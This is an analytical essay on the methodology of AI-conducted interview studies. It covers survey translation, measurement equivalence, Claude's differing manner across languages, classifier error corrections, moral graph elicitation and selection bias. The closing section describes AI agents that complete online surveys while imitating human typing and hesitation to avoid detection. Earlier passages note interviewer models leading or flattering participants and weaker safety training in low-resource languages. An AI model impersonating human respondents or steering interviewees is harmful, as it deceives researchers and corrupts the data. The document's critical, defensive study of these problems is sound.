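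*How Harmful are Survey Translations* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) reviews research suggesting that the language of an interview can affect all four steps of answering a question, from comprehension to response. The risk seems greatest for questions about attitudes and values, where people also differ in what they consider acceptable to say.

### How survey teams translate

Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg note in *Questionnaires in Translation* that translation is the most common way to produce equivalent questionnaires for several countries. Large projects such as the European Values Study use a team procedure called TRAPD, after its five stages: translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation.

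According to the European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation*, at least two translators write independent drafts, then meet a reviewer to compare them. The team can choose one draft, combine drafts or write something new, as Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*. An adjudicator, often the same person as the reviewer, checks the result against the original and approves it for a pretest with people who speak the language. The team also records its decisions so later researchers can tell whether an odd result might come from the wording.

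Comparing independent drafts often reveals ambiguities that neither translator would have noticed alone. Some projects also have translators attempt a version before the original is final, while its writers can still change phrases that are hard to translate. All this takes a lot of time and skilled work.

Back-translation is cheaper. A second translator translates the text back into the original language, and researchers compare the result with the original. The University of Michigan's Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines no longer recommend it as the main method and prefer a team approach.

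An example from Sorato and Zavala-Rojas shows the weakness of back-translation. They had GPT-4o mini translate survey questions into German, and it always translated "extremely" in "extremely important" as "extrem". The human team had chosen "äußerst" because "extrem" often suggests something radical or excessive. Translated back into English, "extrem wichtig" matches the original "extremely important" exactly, while the better version might come back as "exceedingly important" and be wrongly flagged as an error. Back-translation catches omissions and gross mistakes, but it favors literal translations and cannot show how a German reader understands the words.

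Even careful human translators can produce versions of a questionnaire that get different answers. Tsai, Lechner and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*, had 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists translate the same English questionnaire into German. Each of the 32 versions received about 250 responses, and the average answers differed between versions, sometimes substantially. With that many responses, the averages of two identical versions would also differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 times that of individual answers.

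Translators who corrected a machine translation, rather than working from scratch, produced versions that were more alike and drew answers closer to those from the official German version. But machine errors that the translators missed caused a systematic bias. Mistakes in a shared draft affect everyone, as a single interviewer's mistakes do.

### Three levels of equivalence

After a survey, researchers can test statistically whether its questions worked in the same way everywhere. The usual test assumes that several questions measure one underlying value. The answer that person *i* in country *g* gives to question *j* is

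y_ijg = τ_jg + λ_jg η_ig + ε_ijg

where η is how strongly the person holds the value and ε covers everything else that affects the answer. The *loading*, λ, is the amount by which the answer rises when the value is one unit stronger. The *intercept*, τ, is the expected answer from a person with η = 0.

| Level of equivalence | What is the same in every country | What researchers can safely compare |
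|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same questions measure the same value | Very little |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How the value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | The average strength of the value |

Suppose that people in two countries value independence equally, with an average η of 3, and that λ is 0.8 in both. Country A's translators chose a mild word for "independent". Country B's translators chose a stronger one that fewer people would apply to themselves, so the intercept is 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B. The average answers are

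A: 0.9 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.3

B: 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9

If individual answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 42% of people in country A and 27% in country B score above 3.5. A newspaper could report this as a 15-point gap in the love of independence, even though one word caused the whole difference.

Researchers rarely establish scalar equivalence when they use translated questionnaires in several countries. Davidov and De Beuckelaer studied a 21-item questionnaire on human values in two rounds of the European Social Survey and found more equivalence between countries that used the same language. De Beuckelaer and colleagues had earlier studied employees at one multinational organisation. They found scalar equivalence among Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, but not in any comparison involving more than one language. Translation may not be the only cause,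 because countries that share a language often share much of their history and media.

The test can also miss a false difference. If people in one country give higher answers to every question by the same amount, and the loadings are equal, the model will estimate that they hold the value more strongly. A *response style*, a habitual way of using a scale whatever the question, can have this effect. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson reported in 1995 that Japanese and Chinese students chose the middle of rating scales more often than American students, who chose the ends more often. In a 26-country study published in 2006, Anne-Wil Harzing found that students chose the middle more often when they answered in English than in their own language.

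One remedy is to have everyone rate the same imaginary people. In 2004 Gary King and colleagues described surveys in which people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. Respondents also rated short descriptions of imaginary people with more or less political influence. When the researchers used those ratings to adjust for how each respondent used the scale, the order of the two countries reversed.

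### Why these tests do not fit conversations

An equivalence test compares how the same fixed questions work in different groups. In an AI interview, most questions go to only one person, so no one can estimate their loadings or intercepts. The test also needs several measures of each value, and even partial equivalence, a weaker version, needs at least two equivalent measures. An interview may yield only one, such as the category of a person's main wish or Claude's rating of a whole transcript on a seven-point scale. With a single measure, there is no way to calculate whether a higher average comes from a stronger value or a higher intercept.

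Researchers could add a fixed values questionnaire to the interview and test whether it is comparable across languages. Even if it is, the conversations could still differ.

### An interviewer that translates as it goes

A guide with five core questions requires 350 translations for 70 languages, which is a large but feasible job for review teams. But no reviewed translations could exist for the turns the interviewer improvised. If it wrote ten of these in each of 80,508 interviews, there were about 800,000 of them.

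Innovations for Poverty Action's *Survey Translation and Back Translation* describes a similar problem with human interviewers, who each make their own decisions about meaning when they translate questions during the interview. A model is probably more consistent within each language than a team of such interviewers. But if its tendencies differ between languages, their effects do not cancel out when a study compares, for example, Hindi and English speakers.

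Most research on this subject is about questionnaires. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a review of language models in survey research, concludes that translation is well explored but that live interviewing and adaptation between languages are not. In the experiment by Sorato and Zavala-Rojas, the model translated 26 survey items (268 sentences), and its German was usually close to the human team's. It did best when the prompt contained examples from past surveys. Five German specialists compared the two versions blind and generally preferred the human ones, but they were unanimous in this for only five items. The model made most of its mistakes in job titles, gendered nouns and instructions to interviewers.

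German is a favourable case because it belongs to the same language family as English. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas also describe a 2023 study of a personality questionnaire in 33 languages, in which machine translations were most like human ones for languages in that family. Newer models probably translate better than the ones in these studies, but researchers still need a way to notice when they don't. Automatic scoring may be of little help, because the scores can all be too high to distinguish a good translation from a slightly wrong one. In *Questionnaires for Everyone* (2024), a GPT-based tool gave every translation by seven participants 100 out of 100 on both of its measures. It gave the established German version of the same questionnaire 100 on one measure and 98 on the other.

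### A model's manner in different languages

A model's behaviour may vary between languages, as well as its translations. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai in which users asked for something without a single right answer, such as advice about a job. Claude labelled which of 339 values its own replies expressed, and the researchers reduced these labels to four scales. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

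Claude's responses differed most between languages on a scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used polite language, joked and affirmed people's ideas and work. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic does not know why, but says that training a model to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data.

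Both tendencies could influence what people say in an interview. A Hindi speaker might become more confident in a wish because the interviewer affirmed their ideas, while a Russian speaker might begin to qualify the same wish because the interviewer challenged their assumptions.

The results may not apply directly to the December interviews, which took place before the three models in this study were released and used an interviewing prompt that may have suppressed some of the differences. The four scales also capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that a Claude model produced the labels and that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in them. If that model applied warmth labels more readily in Hindi than in English, the labelling alone would produce part of the pattern.

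In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French. The test uses responses to 62 statements to place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers submitted each statement separately and repeated the test four times. In four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, depending on the scale and language, the two models' order in Spanish or French differed from their order in English. Some of these pairs already had similar scores in English.

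The broad pattern held with independent translations, but the size of particular shifts changed with the wording and the questionnaire, and some shifts reversed direction. Researchers therefore cannot calculate a standard correction for, say, Spanish. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also describe a study by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from voting advice tools and found hardly any differences between five Western European languages. Weeber and colleagues kept only the six of 15 models that passed their robustness criteria, which may partly explain the disagreement. A model conducting an interview does not state its politics, so these results apply to interviews only indirectly.

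Languages with little training data deserve more concern. Research cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues has found that models perform worse in some languages and that their safety training is weaker in languages with fewer resources. Models could therefore break a rule against praise or leading questions more often in these languages. A company is also least likely to employ someone who can read these transcripts.

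### Regional differences in the 81,000 interviews

Anthropic's regional results show why these uncertainties matter. The table gives some of its figures, with rounded numbers of participants.

| Region | Participants | Not rated positive about AI | Concerned about jobs or the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
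| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

The third column of Anthropic's chart, labeled negative sentiment, seems to include people Claude rated as neutral, because its 33% average covers everyone outside the 67% rated positive. The 11-point gap between Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa is too large to be due to chance, since even the smaller sample has a standard error of about one point.

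Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries see new technology as a way to get ahead, that AI has not yet visibly affected their jobs, and that Claude's users there may be unusually enthusiastic early adopters. The first two would be real differences in outlook, while the third would be a difference in who uses Claude. If 80% of early adopters and 60% of other users are positive in every region, and early adopters make up four-fifths of users in one region and one-fifth in another, then 76% and 64% of users will be positive. That is almost exactly the gap between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. Selection alone could therefore produce the result, but only if users in the two regions were very different. The label "East Asia" should also be read with care, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China.

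Language is a less likely explanation for the differences in sentiment. Many people in Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda probably used English, as most North Americans did, but their region is the most positive. Claude's warmth in Hindi and Arabic does not fit the pattern well either. South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa are only a little more positive than average, and less positive than Latin America, where most people speak Spanish or Portuguese. Comparing regions using only the English interviews would test this directly. If the gap stayed the same, interview language could not be its main cause.

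Differences in response style are harder to rule out. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of participants expressed no concern about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Participants in sub-Saharan Africa may have had fewer worries, or been more reluctant to criticise a company's product to its own interviewer. People who write less, perhaps because they are typing in a second language, also give the coding model fewer concerns to find. Anthropic reports that most kinds of concern were less common in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Central and South America, a pattern that shorter answers would tend to produce. The gap in worry about jobs between North America and sub-Saharan Africa shrinks from 6.4 percentage points to about 4.5 when only participants who voiced some concern are counted.

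In East Asia, 7% of participants raised surveillance and privacy, compared with 13% worldwide and 17% in Western Europe, and concern about governance was also low. But 18% raised cognitive atrophy, the fear of losing one's own ability to think, compared with 16% worldwide. Shorter answers cannot explain why some concerns were less common there and others more common. Anthropic concludes that people in the West worry about who owns and controls AI, while people in East Asia worry more about how it affects them personally.

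That may be true, but the wording of the question about developments contrary to "what you value" could have contributed. A natural Japanese translation is closer to "what you hold dear", which may bring to mind family and personal growth more readily than public principles such as privacy. Such a pattern could also arise if the model codes answers differently in different languages.

Some regional differences have better support because participants gave reasons for their answers. East Asians were the most likely to want financial independence (15%, compared with 10% worldwide), and Anthropic found that they often connected it with duties to their family. One Korean participant wanted money for their parents' retirement. A response style would not produce a reason like that, although the interviewer could have suggested it. Researchers could check by counting how often participants mentioned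 family before the interviewer did.

### Making interviews comparable across languages

The core questions are the easiest part to protect. A team can put them through the TRAPD stages in each language, and software can then display the approved text word for word. The consent text, permitted acknowledgements and a few stock probes could be handled the same way. In their telephone survey in Peru, Lang and Eskenazi used a fixed script for the introduction and consent, in Spanish with a Peruvian accent, and left the other turns to the model. With 20 short texts per language, a study in 70 languages would need 1,400 approved translations, which would be expensive but would cost far less than having people conduct 80,000 interviews.

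Participants can help find bad translations. *RealityTest* (2026) used machine-translated surveys and asked people to rate how well they understood the scenarios and how natural the language sounded. The researchers could then look for languages that scored below English. Such ratings are easy to collect and worth having, but response styles affect them too. A low average doesn't prove that a translation is bad, but it is a reason to have someone read the text.

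A study must also record which language each person used. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, let 66 people in Brazil choose the language of a voice interview but did not record the choice. They had to infer it from the summaries participants submitted, 65 of which were mainly in Portuguese and one in English. In a larger study, people may switch languages during an interview, so the study should record the language of each turn.

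Researchers can measure the effect of language itself by randomly assigning bilingual people to be interviewed in one language or the other. Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits did this in Estonia with human interviewers. They reported in 2019 that bilinguals expressed more support for gender equality when interviewed in Estonian, which has no grammatical gender, than in Russian, which does. Because the interview language can change people's answers even with human interviewers, a gap between languages in an AI interview would not prove that the model behaved differently.

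An experiment could separate the two by also varying the probes. In each language, half the participants would get improvised probes and half would get fixed ones that a translation team had approved. If the gap between languages is *G*, then

G_improvised − G_fixed

estimates how much the model's improvisation adds to it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an addition of 10 points for a value that about half of people mention, the study would need about 780 people in each of the four groups. This is practical for a few pairs of languages with many bilingual speakers, such as English and Hindi, but not for 70. Bilingual people also tend to differ from those who speak only one language, for instance in education, so the result may not hold for everyone.

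Audits by native speakers can cover more languages. The auditors would read a random sample of the interviewer's turns, along with the answers that came before them, and mark praise, assumptions, unnatural wording and the wrong level of formality. A study would need about 290 turns from each language, preferably one per interview, to distinguish a language in which 20% of turns contain praise from one in which 30% do. Auditors may also differ in strictness, and including the same planted turns in every language would help to adjust for this. King and colleagues used imaginary people in the same way.

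Auditors could also work from a common written standard. Baluta (2026), in *An ILR-Informed Evaluation of Claude Across Six Languages*, proposes one based on the descriptions that US government agencies use to grade people's language skills. Its six languages are all European, and an audit for a global study would have to begin with other languages, where the model is weaker and the company has few readers. If researchers cannot find two qualified auditors for a language, they can still publish what participants said in it, but they should leave those answers out of comparisons between countries.

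## From transcripts to a statement of what people value

Before a study can claim anything about what people value, someone has to sort the answers, count them and choose a few to quote. Anthropic's December 2025 study had 80,508 interviews, too many for anyone to read side by side. Claude conducted the interviews, classified them and picked out quotations, and a small team of researchers then analysed the results. An error at any of these stages can change the published claim, even if every participant was honest and every question was neutral.

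### One wish but several concerns

Claude assigned each person a single main wish but any number of concerns. The shares for wishes therefore add up to 100%, while the shares for the 13 concerns in Anthropic's chart add up to about 194%, because participants raised 2.3 concerns each on average. This means that the worry about unreliability, at 27%, isn't necessarily more widespread than the hope for "professional excellence", which was the main wish of 19%. If Claude had recorded only one main concern per person, the 13 shares could have totalled at most 89%, since 11% of participants had no concerns. Unreliability might also not have ranked first, because many people mentioned it alongside something that worried them more.

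The single-category rule can reverse a ranking. In a group of 100 people, 60 might want both to do better work and to have more time with their families, with work mattering slightly more to them, while the other 40 want only more time with their families. Work ranks first by 60 to 40 if only each person's main wish is counted, but family time ranks first by 100 to 60 if every wish is counted.

The December interviews contain some evidence of how much this matters. In a separate analysis, Claude marked everyone who substantively discussed certain benefits of AI at any point in the interview.

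| Main wish | Share | Related benefit, mentioned anywhere | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time freedom | 11% | Saving time | 50% |
| Learning and growth | 8% | Learning | 33% |
| Financial independence | 10% | Economic empowerment | 28% |

The definitions differ, and the right-hand figures include benefits that people already had and so didn't need to wish for. But a journalist could use the same interviews to report either that half of Claude users care about saving time or that one in nine do.

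Many answers also fit several categories. Claude had to choose one for the participant in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, who wished for help with "researching, organizing, planning, exploring and thinking" because small tasks were piling up around several side projects. That could be "life management", which covers organisational support, or "professional excellence", which covers handing over routine tasks to concentrate on more valuable ones. After the interviewer's next question, the participant talked about arranging and mixing music, which sounds more like "creative expression".

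Rankings are especially fragile when categories have similar shares. "Personal transformation" came second with 13.7% and "life management" third with 13.5%. Moving roughly 100 of the 80,508 interviews from "personal transformation" to "life management" could reverse their order.

Combining categories changes the result again. "Professional excellence" is the largest single category, but Anthropic groups life management, time freedom and financial independence together as "making room for life", which covers about a third of participants, compared with about a quarter for better and more fulfilling work. Anthropic concludes that most people want AI to help them live better, not just work faster. That reading is reasonable, but someone who saw financial independence as an economic goal could group the same nine categories differently and put work and money first.

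Rating scales involve similar choices. In its analysis of economic answers, Anthropic had Claude rate how AI had affected each person's productivity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant increasingly large gains. The average was 5.1, or "substantially more productive", though 42% of participants gave no clear indication either way. The scale can distinguish a modest gain from a huge one, but it gives every loss the same score, whether slight or disastrous.

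### How classification errors change a percentage

Even with sensible categories, a classifier will put some interviews in the wrong ones. Two numbers describe how often. *Sensitivity* is the share of people who hold a value that the classifier correctly identifies, and *specificity* is the share of people who do not hold it that the classifier correctly leaves out. The share that a study reports is then

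observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

If 10% of people hold a value, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 will identify 8.5 of the 10 holders in every 100 people and wrongly include 4.5 of the other 90. The study will report 13%, and about a third of the people counted will not hold the value.

A classifier with these error rates makes rare values look more common than they are and common values look less common, which narrows the gaps between them. A value held by 1% of people appears to be held by 5.8%, and one held by 50% appears to be held by 45%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when 25% of people hold the value.

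In the December interviews, the classifiers flagged 26.7% of people as raising unreliability and 6.7% as raising existential risk, a ratio of four to one. If both classifiers had the error rates in the example, the true shares would be about 27% and 2%, a ratio of 13 to one. The real error rates may be much lower. The geopolitics classifier flagged only about 2% of participants, so it cannot have wrongly included more than about 2% of those who didn't raise that concern.

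The main text of Anthropic's report gives no error rates for its classifiers and leaves the details of the method to an appendix. For a different study, Anthropic tested a sentiment classifier on public datasets. When the only options were positive and negative, it correctly classified 92% of film reviews and 84% of the examples in another set. On tweets, which could also be neutral, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the best system then available. The finding that 67% of participants were positive about AI depends on separating mildly positive people from neutral ones, so the tweet test is more relevant. However, an interview contains far more evidence than a tweet, so it should be easier to classify.

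Misclassification also affects comparisons between groups. If a classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, it multiplies every difference between groups by the same factor, which is 0.85 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.8 in the example. If specificity stays at 0.95 but sensitivity is 0.9 in one language and 0.7 in another, a value that 20% of people hold in both will appear as 22% in the first and 18% in the second, which is another reason to be careful with regional contrasts.

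### Correcting the count, and what the correction misses

Researchers can estimate the error rates by having people code a random sample of the interviews without seeing the model's labels. Solving the formula for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose human coders read 1,000 transcripts and find the value in 100 of them. The model flags 85 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so its sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity is 0.95. Correcting the observed 13% for these errors gives (0.13 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 10%.

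The corrected figure has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the uncorrected share among 80,508 people, because it depends on error rates measured in only 1,000 interviews. The human coders' count from those 1,000 interviews would have been nearly as precise on its own. A second method uses the model's labels more efficiently. Humans confirmed 85 of the 130 interviews that the model flagged and found the value in 15 of the 870 that it did not. Applying those two rates to the flagged and unflagged interviews in the full study also gives 10%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

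The human coders read the same transcripts as the model, so this correction cannot remove anything the interviewer added to the conversation. The interviewer in *anthropic research subject #80,508* called control "so central" to the participant's vision. Claude might then code the interview under autonomy, and a careful human reader might well agree, in which case the correction would count the label as accurate.

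If 10% of people hold a value and the interviewer's questions lead 6% of the other 90% to express it, the value will appear in 15.4% of transcripts. The classifier in the example would report about 17%. Correcting that figure with human coding brings it back to 15.4%, which is still 5.4 points too high, and no one can detect that error from the transcripts.

This problem may be worse when the same model conducts the interviews and codes them. If Claude tends to interpret a wish for tidier notes as a wish for mental freedom, it may ask about mental freedom and later classify the answer under it. Researchers could reduce the risk by having a different model do the coding and by hiding the interviewer's turns from some of the human coders. If those coders find a value less often than coders who see the full transcript, the second group was relying partly on the interviewer's wording. But participants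 often adopt an interviewer's words, so hiding its turns does not remove all of its influence. Measuring the remaining influence requires separate evidence about what the same people value.

### Choosing the quotations

Readers remember quotations better than percentages. Claude picked out representative quotes from the December interviews, and Anthropic's staff reviewed the published ones to remove identifying details. That review protects privacy but does not test whether a quotation is typical of its category.

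Some of the published quotations fit their categories poorly. Anthropic defines concern about misinformation with examples such as deepfakes and propaganda, but the report illustrates it with an American's complaint that an assistant which "sounds sure but is often wrong" creates a permanent "fact-check tax". This is closer to Anthropic's definition of unreliability, which includes the burden of checking what AI produces. Claude may have filed the answer under both, since people could have several concerns. But a reader who relied on the quotation would still misunderstand what 14% of participants were worried about.

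The available categories also affect what a quotation seems to show. The chart of what people want lists a software engineer in Mexico, who can now leave work on time to pick up the children, under "time freedom". The chart of what AI has already done for people has no category for family or free time, so it lists a software engineer in Japan, who left work on time and picked up a daughter from daycare, under "productivity".

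A simple safeguard is to print some quotations chosen at random. In the worked example, about 35% of the people in the category do not belong there, so ten random quotations would almost certainly include at least one that did not fit. Ten hand-picked quotations could all fit, which would hide the classifier's mistakes.

### Building a moral graph

Counting categories also gives a developer little help in deciding how a model should answer a particular person, even if the figure for "time freedom" is perfectly accurate. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed a method that replaces broad labels with values tied to particular situations. All three work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, although Lowe did most of his work on the paper while at OpenAI.

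"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is only a practical requirement, but the wish for intimacy reflects something the person cares about. This definition excludes single words such as "freedom", which are too vague to guide a model, and political positions such as being "pro-life".

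The method, called moral graph elicitation, has four steps:

1. A chatbot shows the participant a difficult message that someone might send to an AI, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and asks what a good answer should take into account. Its follow-up questions try to get from slogans and rules to the values behind them.
2. A model turns the conversation into a values card, a short text describing what to pay attention to, and the participant decides whether it is right.
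3. Participants compare pairs of cards, written for themselves or for others, and judge which value is wiser in that situation.
4. The researchers combine these judgements into a graph. Each link contains a situation and two cards, and points from the less wise card to the wiser one.

Unlike a count, the graph can rank a value highest even when few people mention it, if many others read it and consider it wiser than their own. In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages, this happened with values from women who had sought advice about abortion, although the researchers had not told anyone to treat those women as experts.

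In the same trial, 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other people did not judge their value the wisest. Participants also said they better understood what mattered to them. These results are encouraging for a process about abortion, but approval is weak evidence that a card is accurate, because people readily accept wrong summaries and even defend choices they never made.

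The model's drafting could influence the outcome because values cards have a particular form, and some views may be lost when they are put into it. The paper contrasts the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with two criteria from participants, one of which is to help the person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience. Many people on both sides of the abortion debate could accept that criterion. Someone who believes that God forbids abortion might approve of it, even though it omits the belief that caused the disagreement. Some of the common ground in a moral graph could therefore come from the way a model writes cards.

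The model's writing can also affect the comparisons, because people may judge a card wiser when it is written more vividly. Researchers could test this by having two models write cards from the same conversations and asking separate groups to compare each set. If different values won, the result would depend on which model wrote the cards. Majority judgements can also form a circle, with A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. The graph then has no wisest value, and someone must decide how to break the tie.

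Klingefjord and colleagues left the final stage, training a model on the graph, to future work. AI companies' large public-input exercises since then have used other methods. The trial shows that Americans will take part in such a process and mostly accept its result, but it provides no evidence about how a model trained on that result would behave.

### Whether models read values correctly

Category counts and values cards both work only if a model can infer someone's values from a conversation. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, compared a model's reading of people's values with their own. They had 20 people chat with "Day", a companion based on Claude Sonnet 4, in at least eight sessions over several weeks. They prompted Day to talk like a good friend, and the prompt did not mention values. On average, people sent it 159 messages and talked for more than three hours.

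Participants also completed a standard questionnaire with 57 items covering 19 values. A model then read each person's conversations and answered the same questionnaire on their behalf. Its profiles agreed moderately with people's own. It tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction, meaning independence in thought and action, and to underestimate how much they valued tradition. If a model made the same mistakes across 80,000 interviews, it would describe the population as more individualistic and less traditional than it is.

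The researchers also showed each participant two charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the model's, without saying which was which. In the final choice, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart from their own answers. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Yet 13 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, so at least 8 were convinced of this and still preferred the chart from their own answers.

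Another part of the study suggests that long conversations may add less than expected. Models wrote answers to personal questions, such as what love means, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer sounded like them. Answers based on weeks of conversation averaged 4.8, compared with 4.6 for answers based only on the 19 questionnaire scores.

These results come from a convenience sample of people in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' own networks. Yun and colleagues aimed to study how people perceive a model's reading of their values, not to measure its accuracy. The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard, since people may describe themselves as they would like to be. Participants did identify a plausible cause of error, which is that the model may judge how much people value something by how much they talk about it. One said that someone who keeps talking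 about work will seem to care mainly about work. Another noticed that the model ranked technology and mathematics above subjects that had never come up.

In a harder test, Su and colleagues had GPT-5 use the one-hour interviews to predict how all 46 participants would respond to 25 dilemmas in which values conflict. GPT-5 scored an average of 40.0% with the full transcript, 38.8% with a summary written by the interviewing model, and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the other participants' most common answer scored 40.7%. The results rule out a benefit from the interview of more than about three percentage points.

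Across all 46 people, adding the interview follow-ups to the core questions raised the model's accuracy in predicting Myers-Briggs personality types from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits but not "decision policies", the rules or habits that determine what a person does when values conflict.

To find out why the predictions failed, another model examined 453 errors. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. A separate check, made without access to the answers, found relevant evidence for about half of the 782 combinations of person and question, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation for only nine. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, while guessing the most common answer was right 48% of the time. A few errors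 came from the predicting model's reasoning, which favoured following rules, keeping the peace and honouring every obligation when people had been more pragmatic.

The sample was small, the researchers wrote the dilemmas themselves, and language models did the checking. If people would answer such dilemmas differently on another day, no interview could predict their answers well. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn interviews into rules for an AI system. Knowing that a person values both honesty and kindness does not tell a developer what the model should do when the truth would hurt. Values cards partly address this because they attach each value to a situation. Su and colleagues recommend asking about concrete trade-offs and past behaviour, although their own fixed follow-up questions of this kind did not improve the predictions.

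### Who is missing

A statement about "people" also depends on who took part. Anthropic's report says that "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively", but the people in question are Claude users who accepted an invitation, reached the end and answered the question about concerns. Let *p* be the share of a population that holds some view, and let *r*₁ and *r*₀ be the chances that someone with and without that view ends up in the study. The share that the study finds is

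*p r*₁ / [*p r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀]

Each *r* is the chance that a person uses the product, sees the invitation, accepts it and completes the interview, so it covers dropouts as well as people who never started. If half the population is enthusiastic about AI, and 0.6% of enthusiasts but only 0.4% of others take part, the study will find that 60% are enthusiastic. If both groups were ten times as likely to take part, the study would collect ten times as many interviews but still find 60%, because sample size is not in the formula.

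With this degree of selection, a study of 80,508 people is no more accurate than a random sample of 25, which would typically be wrong by 10 points. Weighting by age or country fixes the problem only if enthusiasm is unrelated to participation within each age group and country, which is unlikely when the invitation appears inside an AI product.

Anthropic's Public Record survey of Americans suggests how much results could depend on who is interviewed. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never use AI and 64% of the whole sample. A study limited to daily users at work would therefore underestimate worry about job loss by 10 points, even if every one of them took part. The 6% of Americans who use AI daily both at work and at home are disproportionately young, male, urban and educated. Nearly two-thirds of them describe themselves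 as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public.

That survey used an online panel and weighted the results to match the population. A stricter approach invites people from a random list of addresses. Epoch AI (2026) worked with the polling company Ipsos to survey 2,021 US adults from a panel recruited this way. People can still decline, but they cannot volunteer just because the topic appeals to them. Researchers could offer an AI interview to such a panel. They would learn more about the public as a whole from 2,000 of these interviews than from 80,000 with users who clicked on a pop-up, although the larger study would still be better for finding rare views and unusual reasons.

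### Answers written by AI

The answers may also not come from the participant. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that he had built an AI agent that could complete surveys. The agent imitates human mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. In his abstract, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he calls language models a "potentially existential threat" to online surveys because a coherent response no longer proves that a human wrote it.

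Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this work treats three problems as one: people who use a model to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a survey panel without human involvement. Maintaining an account is much harder, because panel companies track accounts over time. Evidence that an agent can complete a survey does not show that many are doing so.

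Estimates of how many survey respondents are automated vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Between 11% and 16% of those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, appeared to be automated, compared with 1% or fewer on every other platform. Most of the suspicious responses were poor enough to suggest older, scripted bots. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more than automation did.

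*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found more cause for concern. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, an earlier version of the study reported that verified humans failed tests for AI about 2% of the time, compared with 6% of the time on the panel Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Under the same formula for misclassification, the true shares of AI agents would be about 4%, 8% and 39% if the tests caught every agent. If the tests caught only half, the share on Prolific would be about 8%.

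The disagreement is hard to settle because outsiders cannot check some of the main evidence. Prolific funded the study of ten platforms and supplied its detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. It also reports that Westwood considers the study's claims unverifiable because Prolific has not released the tool. Rothschild and colleagues, one of whom works for Prolific, make a similar complaint about Westwood, who withheld his agent's code. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing methods could recognise fully generated answers but did little better than chance when an agent completed the survey. Combining cues from all of a respondent's answers raised the chance of ranking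 an AI respondent as more suspicious than a human one from 61% to 75%, where guessing would give 50%.

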